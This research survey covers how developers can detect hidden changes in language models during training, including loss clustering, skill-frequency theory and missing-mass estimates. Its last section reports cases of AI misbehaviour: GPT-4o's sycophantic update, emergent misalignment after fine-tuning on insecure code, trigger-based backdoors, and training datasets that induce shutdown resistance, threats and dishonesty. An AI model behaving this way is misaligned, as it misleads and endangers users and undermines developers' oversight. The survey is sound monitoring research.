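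The last step is to decide whether a group shows a hidden breakthrough. For a curve f, they find the step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is where the curve's slope increases most. If the average of these steps over a group falls after the point at which the ordinary loss has flattened, the group counts as having a hidden breakthrough. The paper treats this step as the start of the breakthrough, although on a falling loss curve the expression is largest where the drop levels off. For an abrupt drop the two are close together. The definition also has no minimum size. Every curve has a point where its slope increases most, so the definition finds late changes without requiring them to be sharp.

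### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer model with nine million weights, which they trained for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss every 20 steps on 5,000 output tokens, from 1,250 sums with four output digits each. They also added a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. Because they knew which digits received a carry, they could check whether the clusters matched a real skill.

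| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change credited to individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times, but they did not separate carries. In random three-digit sums, the tens digit receives a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit about half the time. The comparison counts only clusters whose carries fall mainly in those two columns, so a cluster with 51% carries is hardly better than chance. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and held about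 74% of the carries that the algorithm assigned to a cluster along that direction.

A shortage of carries can't explain why the ordinary loss failed. If the sums were drawn uniformly at random, about 39% of the output digits, or nearly 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens, received a carry. The experiment shows that averaging failed, not sampling, and it provides no evidence about how often a random sample would miss a rare skill.

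Averaging over examples was not the only thing that hid the change. When the researchers plotted the median loss separately for digits with and without a carry, the curves were not clearly distinct. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more research on training itself, cites the paper as evidence that splitting the loss by type of sample can reveal breakthroughs. For carries, though, the change became clear only once the researchers had also split the loss by direction.

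Some of the difference between the methods may come from the number of attempts. POLCA produces a set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions, and the table gives the best of them, whereas the ordinary loss produces only one set. The researchers also chose the clustering settings to perform well in this experiment. But each cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce one with 97% carries. With random directions, the method found the carries nearly as well but found very few late changes, so choosing directions of high curvature seems to matter mainly for changes that happen after the ordinary loss has flattened.

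### The Wikipedia experiment

To test ordinary language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Nobody has a list of the skills such a model learns, so they had to work out what the tokens in each cluster had in common. A program tagged each token and the three before it with parts of speech, and accepted a label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of the cluster. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre.

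Four of the 30 directions were dropped because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another, it had to continue a noun phrase in apposition, which renames the noun before it, as in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the loss on similar phrases that were not in apposition, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. Averaging over both kinds of phrase would partly cancel these movements. Ordinary loss curves revealed only a simpler skill, completing multi-token nouns, and showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

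This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because there was no answer key, so a group of tokens with the same grammatical pattern may not correspond to something the model learned as a unit. The labelling would also miss any skill that parts of speech can't describe, such as knowledge of a subject.

POLCA would be difficult to use on a large run. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation, and the researchers used far more frequent checkpoints than developers of large models usually keep. They expect that directions requiring less computation would work almost as well, but they have tested only small models. They also note that a single direction may mix several concepts, and they consider the best choice of directions an open question. The method currently needs the finished run, because the researchers decide which directions to keep by comparing the first checkpoint with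 the last. A developer could therefore use it to find out what a previous model learned and when, but not to get warnings during training.

### Examples that get worse as the average improves

In the five-skill example, every group improved or stayed the same. Real models also get worse at some things while they improve overall, and the gains and losses partly cancel in the average.

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) trained many image classifiers and, for each test image, plotted the chance of a correct answer against the models' average accuracy on the whole test. They called this curve the image's profile. For some images, the profile followed the average closely. Others were easy even for poor models or hard even for the best ones. For the rest, the chance of a correct answer fell over part of the range as average accuracy rose. For example, weaker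 models recognised a Dalmatian in one photograph, but stronger ones also detected a football and no longer gave the expected label.

They collected 1,000 images on which standard models got worse as they improved on the usual test, CIFAR-10. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the new set fell by about 20 percentage points. They used a separate, stronger model to filter out images with wrong or ambiguous labels. Because they selected the images for this behaviour, the result doesn't show how common such images are. However, the decline also occurred in a type of network they hadn't used in the selection. Models pretrained on a larger image collection or on images with captions improved on both sets, so an image that reveals a decline in one training run may not reveal one in another.

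Language models show similar reversals. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) over the later checkpoints, and found tokens with a rising trend in models of every size. On tokens that a model with 1.3 billion weights got worse at predicting, larger models also got worse at first but then improved. A developer who stopped during the decline could mistake it for a permanent loss. The researchers couldn't say what these tokens had in common, and they could classify only about 60% of all tokens because many curves were too erratic.

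A rising loss can also be a sign of progress. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than a much larger one did. The text was fluent but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Models of all sizes at first became better at predicting it. The smallest model kept this improvement, while the larger ones later assigned the text a low probability. A probe set made of such text would show a rising loss in a model whose understanding of language was improving.

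Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the sizes of these groups in *Rho-1*. They continued training a model with 1.1 billion weights on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. It fell on 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. If all the rises and falls were the same size, the rises would cancel nearly half of the improvement in the average. These shares probably depend on the switch to mathematical text, since the model had already learned from a broader mixture.

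Researchers have since used per-token losses to improve training. Lin and colleagues trained models only on tokens whose loss was well above that of a reference model, which raised average accuracy on a group of mathematics tests by 16.5 percentage points over ordinary training on the same text. Wang and colleagues used learning times to give more weight to documents that a model was ready to learn from, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. These results suggest that token-level curves contain information about learning, but neither study tested whether a developer can use the curves to detect an unexpected change.

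### Does the abruptness come from the metric?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create such jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that linear or continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance".

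Suppose a test accepts an answer only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%. It reaches 60% when q is 0.95 and 90% when q is 0.99. A developer who counts correct answers would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, although q improved steadily.

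*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a score improves gradually but the test only records whether it exceeds a threshold. Something similar happens when a model always gives its most probable answer. If there are two candidate answers and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the output changes from wrong to right. The answers in the first section's table of sums could have flipped this way, with no sudden change inside the model.

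POLCA and the studies of token losses are less open to this objection, because loss varies continuously with probability. But the same rise in probability lowers the loss more when the probability starts low. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.1. The time scale of the plot also matters, since a drop that takes 1,000 steps looks abrupt on a plot of half a million steps and gradual on a plot of 2,000.

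Several groups have checked whether jumps still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reexamined two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the Chinese test C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. This suggests that right-or-wrong scoring alone does not cause the jumps, although part of the turning point may come from the model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

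Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed only in their random starting point. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that hadn't. The two clusters remained when the researchers scored the models on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, instead of on exact answers. They found the same pattern on MMLU after resetting the last layer of a 500-million-weight language model in 80 different ways and training each version further. Some versions answered in the right format, and others scored close to zero.

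Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides are partly right. Each run either learns the skill or doesn't, but the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size. So the average over many runs can be smooth even though single runs jump, as the average over skills was in the five-skill example. Their experiments compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly the skill appeared within a run.

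*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in five training runs of a small model, several statistics of its generated text, including word length and the variety of incorrect words, changed sharply between about steps 230 and 250. The paper argues that a change in so many measures at once can't be an artefact of any one of them. However, the measures are not independent, because they all describe the same generated text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent overview, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

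Recording the probability of the correct answer gives developers early warning only of abilities that improve gradually. If a model learns an ability within a few hundred steps and checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, any score will jump from one checkpoint to the next.

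## Why does more varied training data make the problem worse?

Under the miss formula, a larger training set is no harder to sample if each change still affects the same share of examples. But developers usually add new kinds of data as well as more of the same. Each existing kind then makes up a smaller share of the data, and the model has more separate things to learn.

### The same sample spread over more groups

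Suppose the training data are divided equally among groups, such as 100 subjects, and a developer draws 10,000 examples at random as a probe set.

| Number of equal groups | Average examples per group | Groups with no example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | almost certainly none |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost certainly none |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 3,700 (37%) |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 90,500 (90%) |

With 10,000 groups, about 37% have no example and another 37% have exactly one, which is too few to show whether the group as a whole has changed. Restoring the average of 100 examples per group would take a million.

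New data dilute real groups in the same way, even though these are not equally common. Suppose the training data are all in English and one example in a thousand uses a certain skill. The developers then add nine times as much text in other languages, none of which uses the skill. The model still trains on as many examples of the skill as before, but p has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0001. By the earlier formulas, a random sample now needs ten times as many examples to include the skill and a hundred times as many to detect the change in the average. Developers who keep the old English probe set can still track the skill as well as before, but they have no probe examples in the new languages.

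### A long tail of skills

The previous section derived a smooth loss curve from skills that a model learns in order of frequency. An influential version of this idea comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They make three assumptions:

- What a model has to learn divides into separate units, called quanta, and the model has either learned a unit or not. A unit may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.
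- Models learn the most useful units first.
- The frequency with which a unit helps to predict text falls as a power of its rank.

In symbols, the share of examples that use the k-th skill is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, so that the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues then suppose that a model learns a skill only if the training set contains at least τ examples of it. A set of D examples contains about D · p_k that use skill k. The last skill the model learns, with rank n, therefore satisfies D · p_n = τ, which gives p_n = τ/D.

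Michaud and colleagues do not discuss monitoring, but their result and the rule of three together imply that a random sample needs about 3/p_n, or 3D/τ, examples for a 95% chance of including the newest skill. This number does not depend on the exponent α, so the required sample grows in proportion to the training data however steeply the frequencies fall. With more data the model learns rarer skills, which a fixed sample is likely to miss.

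D has to be the number of distinct examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to reused training sets and assumes that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. On this view, a developer needs a larger probe set when training once on ten times as much new text, but not when training ten times on the same corpus.

The required sample also grows within a single run. For training in one pass, Michaud and colleagues assume, as in the previous section, that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. Under this assumption, the newest skill at step 100,000 is ten times rarer than the newest at step 10,000. A probe set that was just large enough at step 10,000 will be ten times too small by then.

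Suppose a model learns a skill only after seeing it in a million tokens (an invented figure). In a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, like that of the larger Olmo 3, the rarest skill it learned would appear in one of every 5.5 million tokens. Even if tokens were independent draws, a validation set would need about 16.5 million of them for a 95% chance of including that skill. That is feasible, since Michaud and colleagues tested models on about 10 million tokens. But if learning the skill lowered the loss by 2 nats on the tokens that involve it, with the same spread of 0.3 nats as before, detecting the shift in the average would take about 5.3 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the whole training set.

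### How rare is the thousandth skill?

If α is 1, the k-th skill has a frequency of about 0.61/k². To estimate α for real language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, their theory predicts that loss falls as a power law in model size, with exponent α. They measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. This gives frequencies of about 0.079/k^1.083. The table applies both formulas to random samples. Its sample sizes and shares are calculations from the theory, not results in the paper.

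| Rank of skill | Examples for a 95% chance of including it, α = 1 | The same, α = 0.083 | Share of examples that use rarer skills, α = 1 | The same, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | 460 | 6% | 78% |
| 100 | 49,000 | 5,500 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4.9 million | 67,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 490 million | 810,000 | 0.006% | 44% |

The exponent fitted to language (α = 0.083) makes any one skill easier to sample than α = 1 does, and the thousandth skill needs 67,000 examples instead of 4.9 million. But the frequencies fall so slowly that the first thousand skills account for less than half of the text, whereas with α = 1 a developer could reasonably ignore the rest. The last two columns assume that the list of skills never ends, so they probably overstate how much of any real corpus depends on rare skills.

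Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The network learned each task abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency. However, the time it needed to learn a task of frequency p was proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so it learned rare tasks sooner than the theory predicts. At that rate, training for ten times as many steps would let the network learn tasks about 17 times rarer, and the required sample would grow faster than the training time.

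### Looking for the skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues tried to use a model's gradients to identify the skills involved in predicting ordinary text. The gradient for a token shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss on that token. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

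Researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above about 0.90, leaving out tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text. They measured the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens and used a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups. Many of the groups made sense, though not all. In most of them the model had to predict the same token each time, usually for the same reason. One more abstract group consisted of numbered sequences that the model had to continue, so the correct token differed from case to case.

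If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each skill, they should fall as rank to the power −1.08. The researchers tried various numbers of groups and measured an exponent of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. On the artificial tasks, where they had set the true exponent to −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The result for language is therefore compatible with the theory, but many other distributions would have passed the same test.

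Sorting each token into a single group assumes that the model needs only one skill to predict it, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, as expected if those tokens depended on several skills. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

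The choice of tokens limits the method's use for monitoring. A very small model already predicted all of them almost perfectly, so the groups describe skills that models learn early. The sample was also small for finding rare skills. By the formula fitted to language, 10,000 random tokens would contain the thousandth most common skill 0.45 times on average, and a clustering algorithm can't form a group from one token or none.

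In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and treated each token as a mixture of patterns. They estimated how each attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) would respond if a given token in its context became slightly more common in the training data. Using 780,000 tokens and a Pythia model with 14 million weights, they found 510 groups with a recognisable meaning, such as opening brackets in multiple-choice questions and commas in lists of email addresses. The groups were also coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 tokens from each of 13 sources, regardless of the source's size, so the group sizes do not directly test the power law.

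### Later tests of the theory

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on the claim that the changes late in training are the rare ones. Wang and colleagues found that the learning times of individual tokens roughly follow a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The model's progress over equal numbers of steps therefore affects a shrinking share of the validation set. They found the same pattern when they compared models trained on 1 to 35 billion tokens and models with about 400 million to 6 billion weights.

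When a model learns a skill depends on the skill's difficulty as well as its frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) derives a learning time proportional to κ/p, where κ is the skill's difficulty given what the model can already do and p is its frequency. Calculating x⁸, for example, is much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers. In an experiment with 64 equally difficult tasks, the network learned frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80. In another experiment, harder tasks built on easier ones. The network learned the easier tasks first when the harder ones were only slightly more common. When the harder ones were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently without building on the easier ones. A skill learned late may therefore be difficult rather than rare, in which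 case a random sample will probably include it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. In the domino model, the loss falls at the same rate with training steps as with model size, which the paper finds fits published results better. This would make late changes even harder to sample. If the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps, then with frequencies of 0.61/k², ten times as much training leads to skills that are a hundred times rarer, rather than ten times rarer. The paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully explains how loss falls, and the model clearly fails for some frequency distributions.

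The numerical estimates for language are less certain than the order of learning. They assume that the loss follows a power law because skill frequencies do. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this by training small transformers on random walks through a random graph of about 8,000 points. Nothing in these data followed a power law, but the loss still fell as a power of both model size and data size.

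Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the power-law exponents in today's language models to general mechanisms, such as the softmax function, which turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. They argue that the frequencies of features mainly affect the constants in front of the power laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead ties the loss curve to two measurable properties of text. Liu and Gore report that this approach predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for data size, which fits early training, but that the exponent later in training is closer to a third. They suggest that each theory may hold for a different stage.

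If Liu and Gore are right, we can infer little from the exponent of 0.083 about how rare the thousandth skill is, and the figure of 67,000 examples has no firm basis. The argument that a fixed sample covers late changes less well than early ones would still hold, because it depends only on models tending to learn common things first, which Wang and colleagues observed directly.

### Combinations of skills

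Many requests need several skills at once. To translate a contract, for example, a model needs to know two languages and legal vocabulary. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) points out that the number of ways to choose k skills from N is the binomial coefficient N! / (k! (N − k)!), which grows much faster than N.

| Skills | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
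| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.25 trillion |

Each combination is also rarer than its parts. If two skills each appear independently in one example in 100, both appear together in one in 10,000. A random sample needs about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including a particular skill, about 30,000 for the pair, and about 3 million for a combination of three such skills. Related skills occur together more often than independence would predict, and unrelated ones less often.

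Wang and colleagues suggest that the long tail of language comes from this kind of growth. Suppose that with each level of complexity, the number of possible patterns grows by a factor of a and the frequency of each pattern falls by a factor of q. The number of patterns with frequency f is then proportional to f^(−log a / log q), which is a power law. Minniti and colleagues give a similar account. Recognising a noun phrase helps a model almost everywhere, but the model seldom needs any one of a vast number of specialised skills, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a loop.

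A developer may not have to test every combination of skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) argues that models learn to combine skills as naturally as they learn single skills, without needing to see most of the combinations in training. Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must write a short text using several listed language skills, gave this some support. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, but the smaller LLaMA-2-70B-Chat struggled with three. The number of skills a model can combine may therefore also change during training, and a developer could track it by testing randomly chosen combinations.

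A probe set needs composite tasks as well as their parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked the accuracy of nine open models on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to put a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so that "write" becomes "WRITING". Models usually reached a given accuracy on a composite task later than on its parts. Someone who tested only the simple tasks would therefore often conclude too early that a model could do the composite ones.

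### Estimating what a sample leaves out

A random sample also contains evidence about what is missing from it. Statisticians call the combined share of all the kinds absent from a sample the missing mass. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and biologists now use the idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate is

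missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / n

If 1,200 skills appear exactly once among 10,000 probe examples, then skills absent from the set make up about 12% of the population. The estimate works because a skill with share p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all skills gives the sum of p · (1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same as the expected share of the population made up of absent skills, the sum of p · (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example of 10,000 equal groups, about 3,700 groups appear exactly once, so the estimate is 37%, which matches the share of groups with no example.

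The true missing mass also stays close to its expected value. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the probability of an excess of 1.8 percentage points or more is therefore below 4%.

With the exponent fitted to language, the expected missing mass is 55% for a random sample of 10,000 tokens, and still 39% for a million. With frequencies of 0.61/k², it is only 0.7% for 10,000 tokens, so a developer who could count the skills that appear once would have a good test of which description is closer to the truth. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the Good–Turing estimate has a small relative error when frequencies have a long tail that roughly follows a power law, but not when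 they fall off geometrically. It also proves that no estimator has a small relative error for every population.

But to count the skills that appear once, the developer first has to decide which examples use the same skill. If every example gets its own label, every label appears once and the estimate is 100%. If the labels are five broad subjects, the estimate is probably zero. Both estimates are correct for their labels, but neither describes the skills a model might gain or lose.

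Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, had an easier labelling problem when they estimated how many mathematical theorems language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged names that led to the same page. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and the like, the count rose to 974 and the estimate to 2,410, which raised the estimated share that the model had not yet named from 41% to 60%. They used a smoothed version of the estimator because the basic one is very unstable when extrapolating to a much larger sample.

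There is no complete list of skills to check labels against. Groups found by clustering gradients are a poor substitute, because the researcher chooses how many there are. If an algorithm sorts 10,000 tokens into 400 groups, each group has 25 tokens on average. Few groups will have exactly one token, so the estimated missing mass will be close to zero even if many skills are rare.

### Do skills move together?

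In these calculations, each skill can change on its own. If skills usually change together, a developer needs far fewer examples. Suppose 10,000 equally common skills fall into 100 blocks of equal size, and the skills in each block change together. A random sample of 10,000 examples then contains about 100 from each block, and it no longer matters that thousands of individual skills have no example.

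The best evidence for this view comes from Liu and colleagues. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The researchers also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would develop without using that task's own results, by combining the accuracy curves of other tasks and giving more weight to those with similar internal activations in the model. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match.

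This evidence has several weaknesses for monitoring. Liu and colleagues computed the activations only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a developer can't use the method for a task the model has never managed. They excluded tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, most of which involved spelling words backwards and stayed near zero. The order was similar across models only when Liu and colleagues used a fixed accuracy threshold, not a fraction of each model's best score. Two accuracy curves that both rise during training will also correlate even if the skills are unrelated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons between models, where the main factor behind benchmark scores largely reflects model size.

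Skills can also diverge, as they did in Kaplan's fine-tuned model and in the continued training on mathematical text described earlier. Both cases involved a switch to new training data, which is when developers have most reason to look for side effects.

Researchers could investigate this using saved checkpoints from a large run. They would need labels for many narrow skills, including rare ones. They would then try to predict how each skill changed between neighbouring checkpoints from the changes in the others. Using changes instead of accuracy levels would remove most of the shared upward trend. The test should include runs in which developers switched data or fine-tuned the model on something narrow. If the predictions were accurate for rare skills in those runs, a modest random sample would be enough for most purposes. If they failed mainly for rare skills, developers would need examples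 of each skill they wanted to monitor.

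## Which behaviour changes have been missed in practice, and why?

In most of the documented cases, a larger random sample would not have revealed the change, because the developers had no test for the behaviour or were watching a score that the change itself pushed up. One way to classify a case is to ask whether ten times as many examples of the same kind, scored in the same way, would have shown the change. If so, the original sample was too small. If the developers had enough results but needed to break down the total score to see the change, an average or a sum hid it, as in Kaplan's fine-tuned model. If neither more examples nor a breakdown would have helped, a test was missing.

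### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By the evening of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started returning users to the previous version.

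OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model felt in practice | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
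| Sycophancy test | – | No such test in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not yet led to a test that every update had to pass. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

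More users in the trial would not have helped. The trial drew on the right population, and its conversations probably included many sycophantic replies. But counting thumbs up means counting a reply the user enjoyed as a good one. More users would have let OpenAI measure approval more precisely, and the case for release would have looked stronger.

The update had also introduced a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, also attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the merged model needed its own tests.

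Suitable probe examples would have been easy to write, such as a user who says they will resign tomorrow because of one rude email and asks for help with the letter. The developer could count how often each version of the model simply encourages the plan. If the rate rose from 40% to 70% (invented figures), collecting one reply per prompt from each version on about 40 such prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

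OpenAI had reasons to run such a test even without hindsight. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. After the rollback, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.

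### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the GPT-4o case, people were using the model in ways that exposed the change, but the scores didn't show it. A probe set can also lack any inputs that would expose a change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment where this would be likely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

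The fine-tuned model also sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

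A developer who drew probe examples from the fine-tuning data would have only programming requests, and adding more of them would not show how the model answered other questions. A standard safety test might also miss the change, because the fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. By contrast, models that the researchers had trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment showed up in responses to harmless, open-ended questions, to which a developer would normally expect harmless answers.

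The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, and the rate also depended on the format, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. When the researchers asked for answers in JSON (a data format) or as Python text, the misaligned share rose. The Python version produced misaligned answers from some models that had shown none with the original wording. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when they wrapped the questions in text that resembled the training data. This suggests that a developer could improve a probe set with little effort by adding a version of each general question in the format of the new training data.

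Some fine-tuned models are misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A probe set of any size will miss the misalignment if none of its examples contain the trigger, so random sampling can't detect it when the trigger never occurs in normal traffic. Suppose instead that the trigger is an ordinary word that appears in one request in a thousand, and that 20% of the answers to those requests are misaligned. Then the probability p that a random request gets a misaligned answer is 0.0002, and a developer needs about 15,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

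Betley and colleagues also followed the change during training, testing an open model with 32 billion weights every ten steps. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they generated 1,000 answers to each question at every test. A separate GPT-4o model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. After removing incoherent answers, they counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They also measured the probability of specific words directly. In one example, a user is tired of her husband, and the reply stops just before either "therapist" or "hitman". The probability of the harmful word can rise long before the model often produces it.

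Models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code began to diverge on these probability measures after about 40 steps, later than they had on the programming task. A developer who followed only the programming task would have seen the intended change but no sign that another would follow.

Betley and colleagues were surprised to find this effect themselves in a laboratory experiment. The experiment shows that a narrow change in training data can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour, but not how often developers miss such effects.

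### Training data with unexpected side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that developers can work out which other behaviours to test by reading the new training data. It cites a case in which Anthropic traced increased dishonesty after deployment in its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 to a set of training data about business skills. Only a few dozen examples of such side effects were known, so Ye and colleagues built a system to produce more.

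Each of their datasets has about 150 prompts with responses. In one search method, a language model writes a dataset from a short description. The system fine-tunes a small model with 1.7 billion weights on that dataset and tests whether the model shows a target behaviour. Other language models judge whether the dataset looks like normal training data and whether they can guess its effect. The system then edits the most successful descriptions and repeats the process. The researchers ran this and three other methods for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

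The four methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. After a stronger judge rescored the answers, 6,575 of the datasets still raised the target behaviour above its normal range. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

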